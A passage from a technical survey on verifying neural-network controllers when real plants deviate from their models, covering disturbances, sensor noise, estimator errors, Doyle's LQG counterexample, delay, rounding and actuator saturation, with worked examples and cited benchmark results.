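The opposite simplification, treating a changing disturbance as fixed, is unsound. It occurs in the 2026 competition's car problem, the only one with an explicit disturbance term. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tool JuliaReach modelled this disturbance as an unknown constant acceleration error of at most 0.0001, so its "verified" result does not strictly cover an error that changes during the run. The difference is probably harmless, because such an error could shift the car by about 0.005 over the problem's ten seconds if the controller did not react, and the goal region is at least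 0.4 wide. However, simulated runs reach that region only at the last moment, so the proof has little margin.

In the competition's aircraft problem, the pilot chooses among up to three accelerations each second, and each choice acts as a new disturbance. Over ten seconds there are up to 59,049 possible sequences. The specification requires safety under all of them, but no tool verified this. CORA and CROWN-Reach tried only the two simplified pilots from the first section, and JuliaReach tried only the one who always picks the middle acceleration. Even the pilot who always moves closer to the intruder may not be the worst case, because an acceleration that looks dangerous now may lead the network to give better advice later. The latest benchmarks therefore provide little evidence of how well the tools handle plant uncertainty.

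### Certificates for every allowed disturbance

A certificate can account for disturbances without tracking reachable sets. By the theorem from the first section, the region V ≤ ρ is invariant if v ≤ κρ, where κ is the fraction by which V shrinks at each step and v is the most that the disturbance can add. In the running example, V = |x| works. With a = 1, κ is 0.5 and v is 0.1, so ρ can be as small as 0.2. With a between 0.9 and 1.1, κ falls to 0.4 and the smallest ρ rises to 0.25. The reachable sets approach these same bounds.

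To check such a certificate, α,β-CROWN must also show that the next state stays inside the box under study. It treats w as another input, so each component of w adds a dimension it may have to split.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoid the extra dimensions by calculating the worst disturbance directly. In their continuous-time model, the disturbance d enters through a fixed matrix G, and its size is at most ε(x), which can vary with the state x. The most that d can add to the rate of change of the Lyapunov function V is ε(x) times the length of the vector ∇V(x)ᵀG. They require V to decrease even then, except in a small ball around the resting point. Inside the ball the disturbance can outweigh the controller, so the proof shows only that the system ends up near the resting point.

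They trained one network as the certificate and another as the controller, then verified both. The table gives results for two-layer certificate networks. The regions are shares of the state space under study, and the baseline is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller.

| Simulated system | State variables | Allowed disturbance | Invariant region | LQR | Time to check the decrease |
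|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Torque of 0.1 N m, plus friction | 71.9% | 23.3% | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | Turning-rate error of 0.1 rad/s | 62.1% | 50.6% | 1.9 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.1 | 39.8% | 0.12% | 1.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Friction of about 0.02 N | 5.4% | 0.19% | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Acceleration of 0.003 m/s² | – | – | 8 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | Force of 0.025 N | – | – | 9.5 h |

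These results are an advance, because much earlier work on neural Lyapunov functions assumed exact dynamics. But the disturbances they allow for are small in the larger systems. The wind force on the 2 kg quadrotor is 0.006 N, and the force on the robot arm equals the weight of about 2.5 g. Verification time also rises steeply with the number of state variables, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that verification can become intractable for systems with many more.

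The same method can cover a model error if somebody supplies a bound on it (how to get one from data is the subject of a later section). The guarantee is then exactly as strong as that bound. If the bound holds only with high probability, so does the guarantee. Wei and colleagues give an example in which the bound has the form

ε(x) = (K_x + K_u·γ)·‖x‖,

where K_x and K_u limit how fast the model error grows with the state and the command, and γ limits how strongly the controller reacts to the state. A more aggressive controller therefore increases the model error that the proof has to allow for. Because this bound shrinks to zero at the resting point, it also avoids the waste of a constant bound, which turned 0.25 into 0.4 in the running example.

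If the equations are linear in the uncertain parameters, apart from a constant term, and each parameter lies in an interval, the worst case for a given state is at a corner of the parameter range, so it is enough to check the corners. With ten parameters there are 1,024 corners. Since a single V has to decrease at all of them, the proof also covers parameters that change at every moment, and it is conservative for fixed parameters for the reason given above.

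### When the disturbance exceeds its bound

Suppose the proof for the running example assumed |w| ≤ 0.1 with a = 1, but on the road the disturbance reaches 0.15. From x = 0.2, the vehicle can move to 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25, which is outside the supposedly invariant interval.

In this example the consequences are mild. If the disturbance stays at 0.15, the vehicle approaches 0.3, far from the lane edge at 2. If it reaches 0.15 only once, the excess of 0.05 halves at every later step. The same error would matter if the lane edge were at 0.25. The proof for |w| ≤ 0.1 would still be valid for starts within ±0.2, but a steady disturbance of 0.15 would take the vehicle from the centre to 0.15, 0.225 and then 0.2625, crossing the edge at the third step.

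Control theorists capture this gradual weakening with input-to-state stability. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) defines it by the inequality

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest ‖d‖ up to time t).

The first term is the remaining effect of the starting state and fades with time. In the second, γ is now a function that is zero without a disturbance and increases with its size. The running example satisfies

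|x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ·|x(0)| + 2·(largest |w|),

which gives an eventual bound of 0.2 for disturbances of 0.1 and 0.3 for disturbances of 0.15. Nobody has to fix the size of the disturbance beforehand. As *Input-to-state Stable Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Realtime Feasibility* (2026) explains, a system of this kind settles completely if the disturbance vanishes, and otherwise ends up in a set whose size depends on the disturbance bound.

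This makes it possible to treat different kinds of error as disturbances. *Large Language Models in the Loop* does this for a language model that sets a controller's parameters. If the loop with ideal parameters is input-to-state stable and the language model's errors are bounded, the final error is bounded in proportion to them. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) uses related certificates for groups of systems with neural controllers, such as cars driving in a line. A disturbance to one car should not grow as it passes to the cars behind.

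For many nonlinear systems the inequality holds only within a region. A pendulum with a weak motor can recover from small pushes, but a large enough push takes it to an angle and speed from which the motor cannot bring it back. The guarantee weakens gradually as the pushes grow, then fails completely once they are that large.

### Errors that scale with the command

Some errors are proportional to the controller's command u. A motor that delivers 10% too much torque makes a large error on a large command and none when the command is zero. We can model this in a proof by adding an error w to the command and requiring ‖w‖ ≤ α‖u‖.

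In the running example, this gives |x(k+1)| ≤ (0.5 + 0.5α)·|x(k)|. With α = 0.25, the factor is 0.625, so the vehicle still converges to the centre of the lane, whereas a disturbance of fixed size can keep it slightly off centre indefinitely.

The condition is closely related to gain margin, a classical measure of how much the actuator's strength can change before the loop becomes unstable. If the plant responds to every command g times as strongly as the model predicts, then w = (g − 1)u, so a proof for α = 0.25 covers every g from 0.75 to 1.25. It also covers actuators whose strength varies over time within that range. Because the condition is symmetric around g = 1, it can exclude gains at which the loop is stable. The running example is stable for any fixed g between 0 and 4, but α has to stay below 1 because α = 1 would allow g = 0, where the actuator does nothing.

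*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) tested such a proof on a simulated pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m. With α set to 0.25, the goal was to certify the largest possible region of angles and angular velocities from which the pendulum stays stable. The results are the areas of the certified regions, in rad·rad/s.

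| Method | Certified area | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear matrix inequalities | 0.80 | 2 s |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and certificate | 6.0 | 21 min |
| α,β-CROWN, certificate trained | 7.1 | 106 min |
| α,β-CROWN, controller and certificate trained | 8.1 | 115 min |

A linear matrix inequality is a condition on a matrix that standard software can solve quickly. Using one here requires replacing the sine in the gravity term and the motor's torque limit with quadratic bounds. The proof must then hold for every function within those bounds, even though the real functions are known exactly. α,β-CROWN works with the known functions directly, so only the actuator error needs a quadratic bound. This change alone enlarged the region from 0.80 to 6.0 for the same pendulum and controller. Training the certificate, and then the controller as well, enlarged it by a further 35%.

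In a second experiment, Junnarkar and colleagues replaced the actuator error with a disturbance torque of up to a tenth of the motor's limit. The region had an area of 0.16 using linear matrix inequalities, 8.2 using α,β-CROWN without training and 12.5 with both networks trained. The proof also bounds the effect of the disturbance, so that the total squared output grows by at most 100² times the total squared torque. This bound is very loose. At the largest allowed torque of 0.075 N m, it permits a typical output of 7.5, combining the angle in radians and the angular velocity. The guarantee that the pendulum never leaves the region is more useful here.

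The verifier's imprecision reduced the verified area only slightly in this experiment. A search for counterexamples found none in a region of area 13.1. If the search missed nothing, a perfect verifier could have increased the verified area of 12.5 by at most about 5% for that controller and certificate. A substantially larger region would require a different controller or certificate.

### The price of a larger bound

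A larger bound makes it more likely that the real plant satisfies the premise, but the conclusion becomes weaker. In the running example, if a can differ from 1 by up to Δ and w by up to W, the smallest invariant interval has the half-width

r = W/(0.5 − Δ).

With W = 0.1, the bound r is 0.25 for Δ = 0.1, 0.5 for Δ = 0.3 and 1 for Δ = 0.4. At Δ = 0.5 there is no bound. The two kinds of uncertainty compound each other, so an allowance that is harmless by itself can make the proof fail when combined with another.

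Some of this loss is real, and a better proof would not remove it. With a = 1.5 and a steady disturbance of 0.1, a vehicle that starts at x = 1 drifts by 0.1 per step and reaches the lane edge after ten steps. A better controller does help. With u = −x instead of −0.5x, the half-width for Δ = 0.5 and W = 0.1 is only 0.2. The pendulum has a similar physical limit. At full strength its motor can hold it still at any angle, but at 75% strength only up to about 50° from upright.

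The rest of the loss comes from the method, as with the linear matrix inequalities that certified 0.80 where 6.0 was possible, or from treating a fixed parameter as one that changes. Better software or a more precise description of the uncertainty can recover it. Engineers can't tell from a failed proof alone which kind of loss is responsible, so they usually also search for an actual failing run. If they find one within the bounds, they have to change the controller or justify a smaller bound. Making the controller more aggressive does not always help, because it will also react more strongly to sensor errors.

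## What changes when the controller sees noisy measurements?

The theorem in the first section requires the controller to apply u = π(x), where x is the true state. A real controller applies u = π(x + v), where v is the sensor's error, or u = π(x̂), where x̂ comes from a state estimator. A proof for u = π(x) covers neither case, even if the plant model is exact.

In the running example with a = 1 and |w| ≤ 0.1, a controller that sees the true state keeps the vehicle within ±0.2. Suppose the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1. At x = 0.2 it may read 0.1, so the command is −0.05 instead of −0.1, and a disturbance of 0.1 then takes the vehicle to 0.25. To allow for this, the proof has to start from

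x(k+1) = (a − 0.5)·x(k) − 0.5·v(k) + w(k).

The sensor error moves the vehicle by at most 0.05 per step. The smallest invariant interval therefore has half-width r = 0.5r + 0.05 + 0.1, which gives r = 0.3. If a can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, the equation becomes r = 0.6r + 0.15, which gives r = 0.375.

Two controllers that perform equally well without sensor noise can also perform differently with it. Both u = −0.5x and u = −1.5x keep the vehicle within ±0.2 with exact measurements. With sensor errors of up to 0.1, the first keeps it within ±0.3 and the second only within ±0.5, because the second controller reacts three times as strongly to every error.

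### Verifying for every error within a bound

For a linear controller, an engineer can add the effect of the measurement noise v to the disturbance. A neural network may react weakly to a sensor error in one state and strongly in another, so a tool has to bound the network's output over all the readings that each state can produce. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) does this for linear plants with neural controllers, assuming that the noise has known limits but an unknown distribution. If the vehicle starts between −1 and 1 and the sensor error is at most 0.1, the tool must bound the network's output for readings from −1.1 to 1.1.

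Gaussian noise is unbounded. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) suggests using a confidence interval in place of a hard bound, but every reading in a run must then fall within that interval. An interval of three standard deviations either side of the mean covers 99.73% of readings. If a run has 50 independent readings, all of them fall within the interval in only about 87% of runs. The proof does not apply to the other 13%.

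The same method works with a state estimator if somebody can bound the estimation error e = x̂ − x. However, a fixed bound ignores how the error evolves. Suppose that the running example has no disturbance or sensor noise, and that an estimator predicts each state with the nominal model and corrects the prediction by half of the last discrepancy:

x̂(k+1) = x̂(k) + u(k) + 0.5·(y(k) − x̂(k)), with y = x.

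The estimation error e halves at each step. Suppose the vehicle's position x starts within ±1 of the centre and the first estimate is wrong by at most 1. A proof that assumes only |e| ≤ 1 at every step cannot show that the vehicle gets closer than 1 to the centre, because the bound on its next position is always 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. A proof that tracks x and e together gives |x(k)| ≤ (1 + k)/2ᵏ, which is about 0.01 after ten steps.

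### Verifying the plant and the estimator together

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proofs of this kind for neural controllers with neural estimators. The estimator predicts the next state with the plant model f. A network then corrects that prediction using the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. The correction is zero when the two measurements agree, so a correct estimate stays correct. The Lyapunov function depends on the state x and the estimation error e, and α,β-CROWN verifies that it shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step.

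One test system was a pendulum with a weak motor whose controller receives only the angle, so an estimator has to infer the angular velocity. Verification took 94 seconds, compared with 33 seconds for a pendulum controller that sees the full state. For a simulated planar quadrotor that measures its height with six LiDAR rays, verification took 8.9 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for a quadrotor controller with full state information.

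These proofs allow the initial state and the initial estimate to vary, but they assume exact sensors and a plant that follows f exactly. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses the same joint state. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, allow a disturbance that changes at a bounded rate, and their estimator infers it along with the state. But their sensor equation has no noise term, which matters because their network receives the measurement discrepancy divided by a small number ε. With ε = 0.01, any sensor noise would be multiplied by 100 before reaching the network.

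Some proofs cover disturbances and estimation errors together for controllers that solve a planning problem at each step. *Robust Output Feedback MPC with Reduced Conservatism under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty* (2020) bounds the estimation error separately for each future step and adds the effect of each bound to the set of predicted states. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) uses a similar calculation in a safety filter, a program that can override another controller's commands.

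### Doyle's counterexample

An estimator usually contains a copy of the nominal model, so an error in the model also affects the estimates. In the running example, a controller that receives the true state stabilises the vehicle for any a from 1 up to 1.5. If the controller uses the estimator above, which assumes a = 1, the limit falls to 1.25. A vehicle with a = 1.4 would therefore return to the centre if the controller used the true state, but would leave its lane if the controller used the estimate, even with a perfect sensor.

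A controller that has to estimate the state from noisy measurements can lose almost all of its robustness to plant model error. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises a quadratic cost on the state and the command. If it receives the true state and gives a single command, it has a guaranteed gain margin: the loop stays stable if the plant responds m times as strongly as predicted, for any constant m above 1/2. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator adds a Kalman filter, the optimal state estimator for a linear plant with Gaussian noise. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this combination has no guaranteed margins.

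Doyle proved this with a plant that has two state variables and one measurement:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w, ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v.

The plant responds to commands m times as strongly as the filter assumes. Stability then requires, among other conditions,

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0.

Here the controller's gain is f = 2 + √(4 + q), where q is the penalty the designer chooses for state errors. The filter's gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the assumed intensity of the disturbance. As f and d grow, the range of m that satisfies both conditions shrinks towards 1. With q = σ = 60, both gains are 10 and the loop is stable only for m between about 0.93 and 1.01, so an actuator 2% stronger than expected makes it unstable. If the same controller could measure the true state, the loop would be stable for any m above 0.2.

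No margin, however small, holds for all LQG regulators. Many individual LQG regulators are robust, and Doyle concluded that engineers have to test each design. The same caution applies to the proofs for neural controllers by Yang and colleagues, in which the estimator and plant share the dynamics f. Their theorem does not show how far the real plant may differ from f before the loop becomes unstable.

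### The estimation error as an adversary

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) verifies controllers against every estimation error within a bound. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards in time from the unsafe set. For each point on a grid of states, it computes the smallest safety margin the system would have during the rest of the run under the worst possible disturbance. A state is unsafe if this margin is zero or less.

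The standard method also chooses the best command for each state, which assumes that the controller knows the state. Lin and colleagues avoid this assumption by fixing the controller and substituting its output into the plant equations:

ẋ = f(x, π(x + e), d).

Only the disturbance d and the estimation error e remain free, and the calculation takes the worst case over both. If the controller is simple, the calculation can find the worst error exactly. For a neural controller, α,β-CROWN first bounds the commands the network could output in each state, and the calculation then uses the worst command in that range. This method is sound but can mark safe states as unsafe.

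Lin and colleagues' first test was an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s that must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. They measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator, then set error bounds wide enough to contain a chosen share of them. With bounds that contain up to 99.68% of the errors, they could prove that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds. At 99.7%, the proof failed for the original controller but succeeded for others with different gains.

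The 99.68% figure is per image, not per run. If the controller used ten images a second and the errors were independent, about 47% of 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the bounds. Most of those runs might still be safe, but the proof would not cover them.

The second test case was a lunar rover that drives at 1 m/s among obstacles and estimates its position from camera images. In the dark, the error bound grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction and by 0.02 radians per second in heading, until the rover switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can safely drive without lights from each state. A neural controller had to switch the headlights on slightly earlier than the planning algorithm it imitated. Random simulation missed many of the unsafe states even with 10,000 runs from each grid point, probably because random errors partly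 cancel while the worst-case errors accumulate in the same direction.

In a simpler version of the rover problem, the set-based tool NNV marked as unsafe a region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one from the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation. The Hamilton-Jacobi calculation is more precise but depends on a grid. With 100 points per variable, three state variables need a million grid points and six would need a trillion. All the tests were in simulation.

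### When no command is safe

Barrier functions can also account for estimation errors. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The usual condition limits how fast h may fall as the system approaches the boundary. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) require a command that satisfies this condition for every state consistent with the measurement. To make this practical, they check the condition only at the estimate and subtract a safety margin of the form a + b‖u‖, where a and b are proportional to the error bound. The margin grows with the command u because a position error also makes the effect of a large command less certain.

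Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested a measurement-robust controller on a Segway that must not cross a line. In simulation, with the position estimate off by 0.4 m, the Segway crossed the line after three seconds under an ordinary barrier controller but did not cross it under the measurement-robust one. They then ran the robust controller on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

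If the error bound is too large, no command may satisfy the condition. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, illustrate this with the system ẋ = x + u, which drifts away from zero by itself and has to stay between −1 and 1. For the barrier h = 1 − x², one standard form of the condition is

1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0.

If the estimate is 0 and the error is at most d, the condition must hold at both x = d and x = −d. Adding the two inequalities cancels u and leaves 1 − 3d² ≥ 0, so no command works if d exceeds about 0.58. The controller has to push the system back towards zero, but the estimate doesn't show which side of zero the system is on.

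In a second example, Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a controller that always picks a safe command if one exists. From several starting points, it still steered the system into a region where no safe command existed. They address this by adding a second barrier that keeps the system where the direction of a safe push is known. If the second barrier has the same problem, they add a third, and so on. The added barriers shrink the safe set, and the method works only for systems where this sequence ends.

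### Learning error bounds from cameras and LiDAR

All these methods need a bound on the error, and for a camera or a LiDAR there may be no realistic way to derive one that always holds. Waite, Geng and colleagues therefore use conformal prediction to estimate one from recorded runs (*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, 2025). They record the largest perception error in each run and sort these values. With 1,500 runs, there is at least a 95% probability that the error never exceeds the 1,426th smallest value during a new run. If a tool then computes reachable sets for every error within this bound, the new run stays inside those sets with at least the same probability. The bound applies to whole runs, which avoids the problem with the 99.68% of images in the taxiing study.

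Cameras and LiDARs are less accurate in some places than in others, so a single error bound can be looser than necessary where they are accurate. Waite and colleagues divide the state space into regions with separate bounds. To keep the overall guarantee at 95%, the regions' risks must add up to at most 5%. If seven equal regions split that risk evenly, each bound has to hold in about 99.3% of runs.

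*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the same group's method. On a simulated car that climbs a hill using blurred camera images, bounds that varied across seven regions of the state space made the reachable sets about 21% smaller in total than bounds that varied only with time, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48. On a simulated F1/10 car with 21 LiDAR rays, the verified distance from the walls rose only from 20.0 to 21.0 cm.

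This guarantee holds only for new runs that resemble the recorded ones. A new hallway can invalidate the bound, and so can a change to the controller, because the car then visits different places and its camera captures different images. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) bounds how each pixel changes as objects move instead of relying on recorded errors, but its tests use simple simulated scenes such as a cart with a pole.

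### Vanished readings

A bound on sensor noise limits the size of an error but not how often it occurs. This suits ordinary noise, which is small and always present, but not rare, large errors such as the F1/10 car's lost LiDAR rays. If the bound excludes these errors, the proof doesn't cover them, but if it includes them, the proof has to allow for every reading being that wrong and usually fails.

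In the running example with a = 1 and |w| ≤ 0.1, the vehicle stays within 0.2 plus the largest sensor error. If a reading can be wrong by 3, this bound is 3.2, which is beyond the lane edge at 2. But a single such reading does not push the vehicle out of its lane. From x = 0.3, it can move the vehicle to at most 0.15 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.75, and the controller then uses later readings to bring it back. If at least two ordinary readings, wrong by at most 0.1, separate any two false ones, the vehicle never gets beyond 1.96. With only one in between, it can leave the lane. A proof can therefore succeed if it assumes limits on both the size of gross faults and how often they occur. It must also cover the network's response to such readings, which may lie far outside its training data.

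Bounds learned from data have a similar weakness. A 95% bound can leave out a gross fault that occurs in fewer than 5% of the recorded runs, but it grows to the size of the fault if the fault occurs more often. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) raises the same problem for measurement-robust barriers, which assume a fixed error bound that unfamiliar camera images can exceed.

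## Can delay, rounding and actuator limits break a valid proof?

The theorem in the first section assumes that the controller computes π(x(k)) exactly and instantly, and that the plant receives this command unchanged. Real computers take time and round their results, and motors have limits. A proof can treat some of these errors as part of the disturbance w. Others, such as delay, change the equations, because the next state then depends on something that x does not contain.

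### Between the samples

A discrete-time proof covers the state only at the controller's ticks, but the plant also moves between them. Suppose the edge of a lane is 2 m from its centre, and a vehicle 1.9 m from the centre is drifting outwards at 1 m/s. If the controller holds an inward acceleration of 2 m/s² for one second, the vehicle is at 1.9 + 1 − 1 = 1.9 m at the next tick. Both samples are inside the lane, but halfway between them the vehicle was at 2.15 m, outside the lane.

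If the acceleration stays below A and the ticks are T seconds apart, the vehicle can stray by at most A·T²/8 from the straight line between two samples. Here this is 25 cm for T = 1 s and 2.5 mm for T = 0.1 s. A proof can add this margin to its sets. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) requires such a margin around an invariant set, but allows engineers to drop it if the sampling period is short enough. Dropping it is often reasonable in practice, but the result is no longer strictly a proof.

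Another solution is to model the plant in continuous time and hold each command until the next update, as *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) does. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) instead assumes a controller that responds continuously, because existing methods perform poorly at high control frequencies. The paper acknowledges that real systems run neither at a fixed frequency nor continuously.

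### One sample of delay

Take the running example with a = 1, no disturbance and a more aggressive controller, u = −1.2x. Without delay, x(k+1) = −0.2·x(k), so the state shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. If each command arrives one step late, the loop becomes

x(k+1) = x(k) − 1.2·x(k−1).

Trying solutions of the form zᵏ gives the characteristic equation z² − z + 1.2 = 0. Both roots have magnitude √1.2 ≈ 1.095, so the state oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 9.5% per step. A vehicle that has been standing at x = 1 moves to −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91, 1.29, −1.01 and −2.55, leaving its lane at the eighth step.

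To include the delay, a proof can add the previous command to the state. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, give the general equations for linear plants. If the delay is a fraction d of the sampling period, the running example becomes

x(k+1) = x(k) + d·u(k−1) + (1 − d)·u(k).

With u = −1.2x, this loop is stable as long as the delay is shorter than five sixths of a period.

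Treating the delay as a disturbance works less well. With u = −0.5x and |w| ≤ 0.1, the vehicle stays within ±0.2 without delay. With one step of delay, an exact calculation on the enlarged state gives ±0.33. A proof that keeps the original state has to count the difference between the late command and the intended one, 0.5·(x(k) − x(k−1)), as an extra disturbance. The vehicle moves by at most 0.5r + 0.1 in one step, so

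r = 0.5r + 0.5·(0.5r + 0.1) + 0.1,

which gives r = 0.6. The same calculation for u = −1.2x has no solution. The size of the extra disturbance depends on how the delayed loop behaves, so nobody can fix it beforehand without analysing that loop.

### Delay on real robots

Delays on robots are often long enough to matter. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) fitted models to the legged robots ANYmal and Tytan and found an overall delay of 7.5 ms on both. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus, 2026) measured more than 50 ms on the Mini Pupper 2, a cheap four-legged robot. That delay would last more than two and a half periods of a controller that runs 50 times a second.

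Testing in a simulator may not reveal problems caused by delay. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many simulators pause the physics while the controller computes, so every command appears to take effect at once. *E2E-Fly* (2026) reports that unmodeled communication delay often causes rapid oscillations or even loss of control on a real quadrotor.

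Some delays are harmless. *SLIM* (2025) describes a legged robot with an arm that uses two networks. One moves the joints 50 times a second, and the other sets goals 10 times a second, taking 20 to 40 ms to compute them. Adding this delay to the goal-setting network's commands did not reduce performance, but making the joint network wait for them could have made the robot falter, so the team ran the two independently.

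Weddington and colleagues trained their robot's network with a model of the average delay and gave it a sense of time. It learned a rhythmic gait that withstood a further 320 ms of delay, probably because a self-sustaining rhythm depends little on the latest measurement. A controller that has to react to an obstacle can't rely on such a rhythm.

### Jitter and missed deadlines

The delay can also vary from one step to the next, which engineers call jitter. One remedy is to apply every command at the start of the next period, even if the computer finishes early. The delay is then exactly one period, unless the computation overruns and misses the deadline. In that case, the system can either hold the previous command or send zero.

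When a controller misses a deadline, the choice between holding the old command and sending zero can decide whether the loop is stable. Suppose the controller u = −1.2x acts without delay but misses every second deadline. If the system holds the old command, a vehicle at 1 moves to −0.2 and then to −1.4, so its distance from the centre grows by 40% every two steps. If the system sends zero, the vehicle moves to −0.2 and stays there until the next command, so the loop converges.

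A proof needs a limit on how many deadlines the controller can miss in a row. Hobbs, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Embedded Controllers under Implementation Platform Timing Uncertainties*, studied a linear controller that steers an F1/10 car back to a straight path from 10 cm away. The controller sends one command every 20 ms, and the steering is set to zero after a missed deadline. They required that missed deadlines never shift the car more than 1 cm from the course it would otherwise take.

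| Misses allowed in a row | Bound on the shift | Within 1 cm? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.70 cm | Yes | Yes |
| Two | 1.69 cm | Not proved | Yes |

A stability proof would therefore not have revealed the difference. The bound of 1.69 cm is an over-approximation, so the car may still stay within 1 cm. The team computed these bounds by following every pattern of met and missed deadlines for 16 steps, enclosing the resulting states in boxes and repeating the process from those boxes. A cruder method, which ignored the limit on consecutive misses, gave a bound of 887 for the first case, too large to be useful. Holding the old command gave the smallest bounds from most starting points in three of the team's four test systems, including the car, so the result for u = −1.2x does not generalise.

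For nonlinear plants, *SAW* (2020) checks safety over unlimited time when the number of missed deadlines is limited, but someone must still justify that limit. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) compiles networks into code whose longest running time engineers can calculate if the processor is predictable too. Xu and colleagues point out that modern processors are often unpredictable because rare computations take far longer than usual.

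*Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) certifies neural controllers for delays of any length. Only some plants allow this. In the running example with a = 0.4 and u = −0.5x, the next state is at most 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 times the largest recent state, however late the command arrives. With a = 1, no such proof exists, because a long enough delay destabilises the loop for any controller u = −Kx with K > 0.

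### Rounding

Rounding usually fits inside a disturbance bound. If a sensor reports distances to the nearest centimetre, rounding adds an error of at most half a centimetre, which a proof can treat as sensor noise. *Safety and Security* (2026) treats the rounding of both states and commands this way in the stability proof of a predictive controller that works on encrypted data.

However, some proofs give guarantees that even the smallest error can break. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, give the example of a robot that can only drive towards a wall. At distance p it may choose any speed v ≥ 0 with p − Tv ≥ 0, where T is the longest time between decisions. In exact arithmetic this rule prevents a collision, but at p = 0 the robot must choose exactly v = 0, and any positive error causes one. Stopping earlier only postpones the collision, because the error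 can recur in every cycle. If the robot can also reverse, it can undo such errors, and a safe command always exists as long as the speed error is at most half its maximum speed.

A published proof had the same flaw. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) verified a neural cruise control for unlimited time, but the underlying safety rules relied on braking at exactly the maximum rate. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the rules and verified the network again, now allowing its acceleration command to be wrong by up to 1.0, which took 9.3 minutes instead of 2.0. They then generated chip code whose rounding error is guaranteed to be at most 1.0. Rounding alone could use the whole allowance, so the proof would need a larger one to cover errors in the brakes as well.

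If a network chooses among a few fixed actions, a tiny rounding error near a decision boundary can change the action completely. The proof must then show that every action the error could cause is safe. Teuber and colleagues did this for a second cruise control and for two networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft.

The verifier may also make rounding errors. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ equals 0 but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 equals 1, so the same network can give different outputs on machines that add in a different order. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited such errors to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's results for a trained network. They also constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong answers. These were deliberate attacks, and ordinary rounding errors are often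 tiny. In the wall example, a 32-bit version of the controller was off by at most 0.0000054.

### Actuator limits

Consider a plant that drifts away from the centre by itself, with an actuator of limited strength:

x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k), with |u| ≤ 0.1.

A proof that ignores the actuator limit |u| ≤ 0.1 would show that u = −0.5x stabilises the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u from any starting point, since the state shrinks by 30% at each step. With the limit, the strongest correction for a positive x is u = −0.1, and the next state, 1.2x − 0.1, is smaller than x only if x is below 0.5. From 0.6, the state grows to 0.62, 0.644 and 0.673 even with the actuator at its limit. No controller can recover from |x| above 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 it can only hold the state in place. A disturbance of up to 0.05 lowers this threshold to 0.25, because it can cancel half of the actuator's maximum output.

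Saturation does not fit well inside a fixed disturbance bound, because the gap between the requested and the delivered command grows with the request. But it is easy to include exactly if the limit c is known. The delivered command is

−c + ReLU(u + c) − ReLU(u − c),

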